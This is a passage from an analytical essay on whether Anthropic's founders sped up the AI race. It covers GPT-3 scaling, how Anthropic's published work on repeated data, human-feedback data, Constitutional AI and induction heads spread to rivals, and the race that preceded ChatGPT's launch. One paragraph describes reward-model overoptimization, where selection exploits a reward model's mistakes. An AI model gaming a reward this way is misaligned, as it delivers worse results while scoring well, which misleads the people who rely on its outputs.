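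Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a history of OpenAI, argues that no other company or investor put money into scaling without reservation until after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. By her account, GPT-3 excited researchers far more than it did the executives who controlled their budgets. Researchers at Meta pressed their leaders without success for the resources to build large language models, then gathered what computing power they could on their own initiative. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, disliked OpenAI's reliance on scale and expected it to reach its limits soon. The Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu pursued large models alongside their other projects.

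A Chinese AI researcher told Hao that what OpenAI did could have happened only in Silicon Valley. He said China had the talent, but no team there could have raised a billion dollars without explaining exactly what the technology would look like and what it would be good for. Hao came to think that even most of Silicon Valley would not have funded it, and that it took OpenAI's combination of billionaire founders, unusual ideology and Altman's skill at raising money.

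Remmelt Ellen, a critic of Anthropic from within the AI safety community, builds on Hao's reporting to make a stronger claim about the founders. He guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and holds that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles. He argues that no other company was prepared to train transformers on text at this scale, and that Google had refrained from using copyrighted text. He also thinks that without the enlarged GPT-2 that won over Bill Gates, Microsoft might not have invested its billion dollars, and OpenAI could then have run out of computing power or even collapsed.

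Ellen's claim that nobody else was prepared to train at this scale is weak. DeepMind and Google both did so before ChatGPT, and PaLM used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. Gopher and PaLM came after GPT-3, and GPT-3 helped bring about Gopher, but Google had finished Meena before OpenAI published anything about GPT-3. Google had not avoided copyrighted text either. It trained T5 on about 750 gigabytes of ordinary web pages, more than the 570 gigabytes of filtered web text that OpenAI prepared for GPT-3.

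The argument about Gates is stronger but depends on a single meeting. Microsoft's other leaders already favoured the investment, so the deal might have gone ahead without that meeting, perhaps on worse terms for OpenAI.

Hao's claim fits the same evidence better, because DeepMind and Google paid for large experiments like Gopher and PaLM but did not reorganise themselves around scale. DeepMind kept Gopher to itself for a year. Google's leaders did not take up Jeff Dean's proposal to pool the company's computing until ChatGPT alarmed them. Google had been slow before. Big Technology writes that after inventing the transformer, the company "mostly sat on it".

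Anthropic is a partial exception to Hao's rule, since it had raised about $700 million by April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT. But most of that money came from one investor, FTX, and it went to people who had built GPT-3, so it is weak evidence of what investors would have done if those people had never worked on language models.

Ellen's "few years" is an estimate for a world without OpenAI, which is a much bigger change than removing only Amodei's group from OpenAI. Without OpenAI, Google would probably still have built a capable chatbot by 2021 or 2022. But it had declined to release Meena, and it had a profitable search business and a reputation to protect, so the public could well have waited years for something like ChatGPT.

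If OpenAI had existed without Anthropic's founders, the wait would probably have been much shorter. Altman was keen to sell products, and people who stayed at OpenAI released ChatGPT nearly two years after the founders had left. ChatGPT depended on learning from human feedback, which Amodei and Brown had helped to develop, but researchers at DeepMind had helped to develop it too. A delay of about a year, caused by a later GPT-3, is a more reasonable guess than a delay of several years.

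### Was it inevitable?

One justification for scaling up GPT was that another company would soon do so anyway. Ellen attributes this reasoning to Amodei's group and considers it a poor excuse. Turc, who had no stake in OpenAI's reputation, agreed that "somebody else would have inevitably reached the same scale", but told Cottier she could not make an educated guess about when.

The argument depends heavily on how far behind OpenAI the nearest rival was. If the gap had been a month, OpenAI's decision would have affected little except who got the credit, but if it had been five years, the decision would have deprived governments and safety researchers of five years to prepare. A gap of about a year is closer to a month than to five years, but it is still long enough that the founders can't dismiss their own influence. The argument is weaker for funding, because the companies that could most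 easily have spent billions were not doing so.

People who believe a development is inevitable, and act on that belief, also help to bring it about. Branwen quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote that the most important thing the United States revealed about the atomic bomb was that building one was possible. Wiener thought that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already about halfway to finding it. GPT-3 similarly showed other laboratories that scaling could work. But in 2020 Branwen doubted that it would lead many organisations to change their research philosophy, let alone start an arms race.

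Paul Christiano has replied to critics of this sort of work that a year of early progress brings much more powerful AI less than a year closer, because the early progress partly uses up growth that would have come later. He is not a neutral judge, since he led the development of learning from human feedback at OpenAI and later became a trustee of Anthropic.

Suppose spending on AI had started to climb a year later than it did. Chips would have been cheaper by then and researchers would have known more, so companies would have seen better results for their money and raised their spending faster. As an invented example, suppose spending triples every year after the early start and grows 3.5 times a year after the late one. It would grow a thousandfold in 6.3 years after the early start and in 5.5 years after the late one. Including the one-year delay, spending after the late start would reach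 that level only about three months later.

The size of the effect depends on how much faster spending would grow in a world where scaling started a year later. If spending tripled every year in both worlds, the one that started earlier would stay a full year ahead. It might keep that lead or even extend it, because early products bring in revenue and attract talented people to the field. Earlier demand also leads companies to order chip factories and power stations sooner, and these take years to build.

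Christiano's argument is most convincing for GPT-3, because a lab that trained such a model in 2021 could buy better chips and download better software than OpenAI had in 2020. It is less convincing for the rush of investment after ChatGPT, which paid for data centres and chips that the industry would otherwise have built later.

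## Did founding Anthropic itself pass capability knowledge to others?

The founders' move took know-how from OpenAI to one new company. For the founding of Anthropic to have spread it further, some of that know-how had to leave again, through papers, products or staff. Critics who think this happened need four claims to be true:

1. The founders knew things about training large language models that few other people knew.
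2. Anthropic used that knowledge outside OpenAI.
3. Anthropic's papers, products or staff passed it on to other developers.
4. Those developers would not otherwise have had it so soon.

The claim that this knowledge was scarce is fairly accurate for January 2021. DeepMind had just finished Gopher, but very few people had kept a training run of that size from failing. Anthropic clearly used the knowledge, since it trained a 52-billion-parameter model within a year. Whether founding Anthropic spread the knowledge to others therefore depends mostly on what knowledge left the company and whether other developers already had it.

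### What Anthropic meant to hold back

Anthropic planned from the start to keep its models' core technical details to itself. *Core views on AI safety*, published in March 2023, set out a fuller policy. The company generally doesn't publish capabilities research, including anything that makes language models more efficient, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. It does publish methods for making models more helpful, honest and harmless, which it calls "alignment capabilities", as well as research into whether those methods work and what happens inside the models.

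The weak point in this policy is alignment capabilities, for which Anthropic's own examples include reinforcement learning from human feedback. A model that follows instructions well is also a better product, and Anthropic acknowledges that such techniques are often "pragmatically useful and economically valuable". Anthropic can therefore keep its promise about capabilities and still publish alignment research that helps a competitor sell a chatbot.

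Chris Olah has written that Anthropic does not consider any research area automatically safe to publish. It weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up progress, and has a formal review procedure for difficult cases.

### Papers on pre-training

Anthropic's first paper on its own models disclosed more about pre-training than the later policy might suggest. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) gave the layer count, width and training compute of seven models. It also listed the training data, which was 55% filtered web pages, 32% books from the internet and 10% Python code, with a few smaller sources. The models could take in 8,192 tokens at once, four times as many as GPT-3.

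A competitor would have found some of this useful, but little of it was new. Askell and colleagues wrote that they had trained the models in much the same way as GPT-3, and they took most of the smaller data sources from The Pile, a public collection. Four other groups had already announced models with more than 170 billion parameters. Anthropic did not release its models, but Askell and colleagues acknowledged that their comparisons of how different training methods scale might help improve capabilities "without regard for safety".

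In February 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic argued that developers can predict a model's loss but not which abilities it will gain. Their argument may have made the business case for scaling easier to understand, but Kaplan and colleagues had published the method for predicting loss two years earlier.

The most practical pre-training result came in May 2022, when Hernandez, Brown and colleagues published *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, a study of models trained on some of the same text many times. The co-authors included five founders who had worked on GPT-3. In the main experiments, 90% of the training tokens were fresh and 10% were repeats of a small sample. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times reduced the performance of an 800-million-parameter model to about that of a model half its size.

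A few repeats did little harm, and so did a very large number. The team suspects that the damage peaks in between, where the model can just about memorize the repeated text but needs much of its capacity to do so. The number of repeats at which serious damage begins falls as models grow, roughly as

E ≈ 4.2 × 10^6 / N^0.56

where N is the number of parameters. This gives about 43 repeats for the 800-million-parameter model and about 2 for a model of GPT-3's size. GPT-3 had read some of its best sources about three times, so some of the people who built it were now warning other developers that its recipe might have a flaw. Hernandez and colleagues thought the damage to real models would be milder than the formula suggests, because developers train them on far more than the 100 billion tokens used in the experiments.

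*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), which describes models built in Abu Dhabi, cites Anthropic's finding as a reason to remove duplicates from web text. It also cites *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), by a team mostly from Google, and the Falcon team used that paper's settings for removing duplicates. The Google paper came out ten months before Anthropic's, so Falcon's developers would have had good reason to clean their data anyway, but Anthropic's paper showed how much damage a small amount of repetition could do.

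Other researchers have since refined the earlier results. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) finds that a model still learns something from repeated text, but that repetition also does harm, which grows faster than the number of repeats and is greater for larger models.

### Human feedback

Other developers made much more use of Anthropic's work on human feedback. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues paid workers to talk with language models and choose between two replies at each turn. Some asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, so that a reward model could learn what to avoid.

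Feedback training made small models worse at standard tests, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before when given no examples and about as well when given several. It also improved the programming ability of models already trained on code. This was commercially encouraging, because a developer could conclude that making a large model better behaved need not make it less capable.

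The method was already public. Google had described LaMDA, a chatbot improved with human ratings, in January 2022, and OpenAI had published InstructGPT in March, a month before Anthropic's paper. Bai and colleagues described both as particularly similar to their own work. Anthropic also released its comparison data for free, which was harder to get than the method. Its researchers argued that people could misuse language models but that "no such argument can be made for alignment data", and that safety would suffer if each company kept such knowledge to itself.

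Meta took up the offer. *Llama 2* (2023) lists the human comparisons that Meta used to train the reward models for its chatbot:

| Source of comparisons | Number | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1,418,091 | 799 |
| Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites | 1,038,480 | 440 |
| OpenAI, summaries | 176,625 | 371 |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 122,387 | 252 |
| Stanford University | 74,882 | 338 |
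| Anthropic, harmlessness | 43,966 | 153 |
| Text generated by a model | 33,139 | 123 |
| OpenAI, answers researched on the web | 13,333 | 237 |

Anthropic supplied less than 6% of the comparisons, slightly fewer than OpenAI. Anthropic's comparisons mattered more at the beginning, when Meta used public data to start training its reward models while it collected its own data. Meta also kept all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons in the training data for its final safety reward model. Meta then released Llama 2 for public download, so Anthropic's data helped improve a model that almost anyone could use.

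Anthropic's influence on Llama 2 was probably greater than the count suggests. In 2021 Askell's team had turned votes on Stack Exchange into cheap training data for reward models. They scored each answer by

log₂(1 + upvotes),

rounded to the nearest whole number, and added 1 if the person who asked the question had accepted the answer. An answer with 7 votes therefore scored 3, or 4 if accepted, and any two answers with different scores made a comparison. Researchers at the company Hugging Face later used the same rule to build the public dataset that supplied Meta's million Stack Exchange comparisons. Even so, Meta could afford to collect 1.4 million comparisons of its own, so the public data probably saved it some time and money at the start without deciding whether it could build a chatbot.

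OpenAI used Anthropic's work as well. Researchers measure how far feedback training has moved a model from the original with a quantity called KL divergence. Anthropic's team found that for much of training the reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of this divergence. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), three OpenAI researchers, including John Schulman, adopted that square root as their measure of distance, d, and credited Anthropic for it. For a method that generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, they found that the true quality of the result follows

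R = d(α − βd)

where α and β are fitted numbers. Quality rises at first, then falls as the method increasingly selects answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Knowing where the peak lies helps a developer avoid a misbehaving model, and also helps it avoid a bad product.

The clearest case of a competitor adopting an Anthropic method came later. *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced much of the human labelling with labelling by a model. A model criticizes and rewrites its own answers using a written list of principles, and then a model judges which of two answers fits the principles better. Those judgements are used to train the reward model for harmlessness, while people still supply the comparisons for helpfulness. The method appeals to developers because a model's judgements cost far less than a person's.

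The Chinese company DeepSeek used this approach for questions whose answers a program cannot check, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek-V3 voted on the quality of answers, and the votes served as feedback in its own training. The company credited Anthropic's method by name and reported that it "significantly" improved the model's performance in subjective evaluations, but gave no figure for this method alone. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about written safety rules, also uses this kind of feedback. This is much weaker evidence than DeepSeek's own account, because it rests on a resemblance that outsiders noticed.

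Constitutional AI gave competitors useful knowledge, but Anthropic developed the method almost two years after the founders left OpenAI. The comparison data and the study of repeated text were also new work, not knowledge taken from OpenAI. The founders' scarcest knowledge was how to debug enormous training runs and avoid experiments that had already failed, and none of these papers explains how to do either. So there is strong evidence that Anthropic spread new research, but only weak evidence that its papers passed on OpenAI's unpublished know-how.

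### Interpretability

Interpretability research looks less useful to a competitor, but it has also had uses that Anthropic probably did not intend. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) studied induction heads, a mechanism that helps transformers continue patterns. If "Mr Dursley" appears earlier in a passage, then when "Mr" appears again, an induction head finds the earlier "Mr" and raises the probability of "Dursley". The team found evidence that this mechanism accounts for much of a model's ability to learn from its prompt.

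Other researchers turned the discovery into a test for new kinds of network. Transformers compare each token with every earlier one, so this part of the computation grows with the square of the text's length. State-space models avoid that by carrying forward a compact summary of the earlier text, but early versions were worse at language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) trained tiny two-layer networks to recall the token that had followed a special marker, a task based on induction heads. The paper used this and similar tests to find out what state-space models lacked and to design a better one.

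This case worried some safety researchers, and *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* became a debate about whether such findings make models more capable. One reply in 2023 was that no capability gain credited to interpretability had yet contributed to a leading model. That reply is now somewhat dated, because the designers of Mamba, a later state-space model, also tested it on an induction-head task, and in 2024 AI21 Labs released a large model that combined Mamba with a transformer. *Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025) still used the task as a benchmark. But researchers still had to invent the designs, since a benchmark only shows whether a design works. They were already working on alternatives to transformers before Anthropic published.

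### Holding Claude back, and then selling it

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Elsewhere, it said that training finished that summer. It began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. The delay was a sacrifice, because a release in mid-2022 would have come before ChatGPT.

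A commenter questioned that explanation in the online discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*. The commenter had heard from an employee that Anthropic wanted to stay near the front of the field but not at the very front, to avoid making the race worse. But if the gap had merely narrowed, the commenter pointed out, Claude was apparently still ahead of the public state of the art when Anthropic released it. OpenAI released GPT-4 on the same day as Claude, so any lead ended immediately.

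Remmelt Ellen argues that the restraint did not last. In April 2023, a month after the strategy statement, the press obtained an investor pitch in which Anthropic planned to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the best then available. Anthropic later offered some features before OpenAI did, including prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and, in October 2024, an early agent that could operate a computer. Ellen concedes that none of these was a major advance, but he is right that Anthropic was by then competing on capabilities.

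Selling a model also exposes it to imitation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude as training material. The accusation comes from a competitor that also wanted stricter controls on chip exports to China. If it is roughly correct, rivals have gained far more from Claude's answers than from any of the early papers, although the companies would have learned from Claude's behaviour and not from Anthropic's secret training methods.

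Anthropic has also given away some tools that make models more useful. In November 2024 it published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect a model to outside software and data, and OpenAI adopted it a few months later. Anthropic's 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for leading developers to publish test results, safety frameworks and regular reports on risk. The public would learn more about what models can do and how dangerous they are, but developers would not have to explain how to train one.

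### People who came and went

The founders have stayed at Anthropic, so the people with the scarcest knowledge have not taken it to a third company. Some of their colleagues have left. Neel Nanda worked on interpretability with Olah, then left to do independent research and produce teaching materials for the field, as he discussed on the podcast AXRP (2023). He now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Andi Peng, who had helped to train several versions of Claude after pre-training, co-founded a new laboratory, humans&, which raised $480 million in January 2026.

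The best-known moves were from OpenAI to Anthropic. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling very capable AI, joined Anthropic in May 2024 after criticizing OpenAI's attitude to safety. Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had led much of its work on reinforcement learning and ChatGPT, followed in August. He left Anthropic after about six months and became chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

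A job change gives someone the opportunity to pass on knowledge, but it doesn't prove that they did. Schulman, for example, joined Thinking Machines after nine years at OpenAI and half a year at Anthropic, and outsiders can't tell which experience he draws on. Proof would require something like the memo that Geoffrey Irving brought to DeepMind, and nothing as specific seems to be public about anyone who left Anthropic.

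Knowledge can also spread without anyone changing jobs. Leike and Jeff Wu, both then at OpenAI, commented on drafts of Anthropic's 2021 paper on language assistants and its 2022 paper on human feedback, and are thanked in the papers. Safety researchers at OpenAI were therefore reading Anthropic's unpublished work within a year of the split.

### One more competitor

A new company can speed up its rivals without teaching them anything, and the best example is the launch of ChatGPT. In a June 2026 Reuters report republished by Inside Retail, four people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot in mid-November 2022. Altman told his staff to prepare a competing product as fast as possible, and they released ChatGPT two weeks later. OpenAI had been considering a launch in March 2023, alongside GPT-4.

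OpenAI did not need any technical knowledge from Anthropic to do this. Some of its employees were already building an assistant, and Schulman was working separately on a chat interface. OpenAI learned from the rumour only that it might come second. Anthropic had held Claude back partly to avoid speeding up the race, but news that the model existed sped it up anyway.

Another explanation for the timing comes from a February 2023 Forbes article, quoted by Willison (2025). It reported that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot the previous autumn to work on more specialized products. OpenAI returned to the idea in November, after those products failed to catch on inside the company and when image generators such as Stable Diffusion were attracting a lot of attention. Both accounts could be true, since a company that had shelved its chatbot and been disappointed by the alternatives would be especially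 sensitive to a rumour about a rival. If the rumour was decisive, it brought the launch forward by about three and a half months.

That is a short time, but the launch affected far more than OpenAI. *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*, an article republished by the AI Now Institute, notes that ChatGPT probably pushed other companies to release products, including Google, which launched its chatbot Bard in March 2023. The rush of investment also began a few months earlier than it otherwise would have.

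The two companies have continued to react to each other. According to Inside Retail, Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models around late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. A year later, Anthropic's progress with its programming tool, Claude Code, led OpenAI to put more resources into its own, Codex. Each company learned from the other's products what was worth building, but still had to work out how to build it.

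Ellen thinks the two most harmful things Amodei's group did were scaling GPT rapidly and founding a competitor. The founders did mean to compete. One person who left with Amodei told Karen Hao that they were "on a clock", because scaling laws implied that the cost of training a leading model would keep rising and they would soon be unable to catch up. Infinity Compliance's *Why Anthropic has edge over OpenAI in IPO race* notes that in June 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, while Amodei had recently called on the industry to pause development.

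Ellen does not estimate how much time the extra competitor saved, and the comparison is hard to make. If the founders had stayed, OpenAI would have kept a stronger team and might have built GPT-4 sooner, but it would also have had less reason to hurry, at least until Google became a serious rival. Splitting one team into two probably slowed OpenAI's research a little in 2021 and 2022. By late 2022 the added competition was speeding it up, and that has probably been the larger effect since then.
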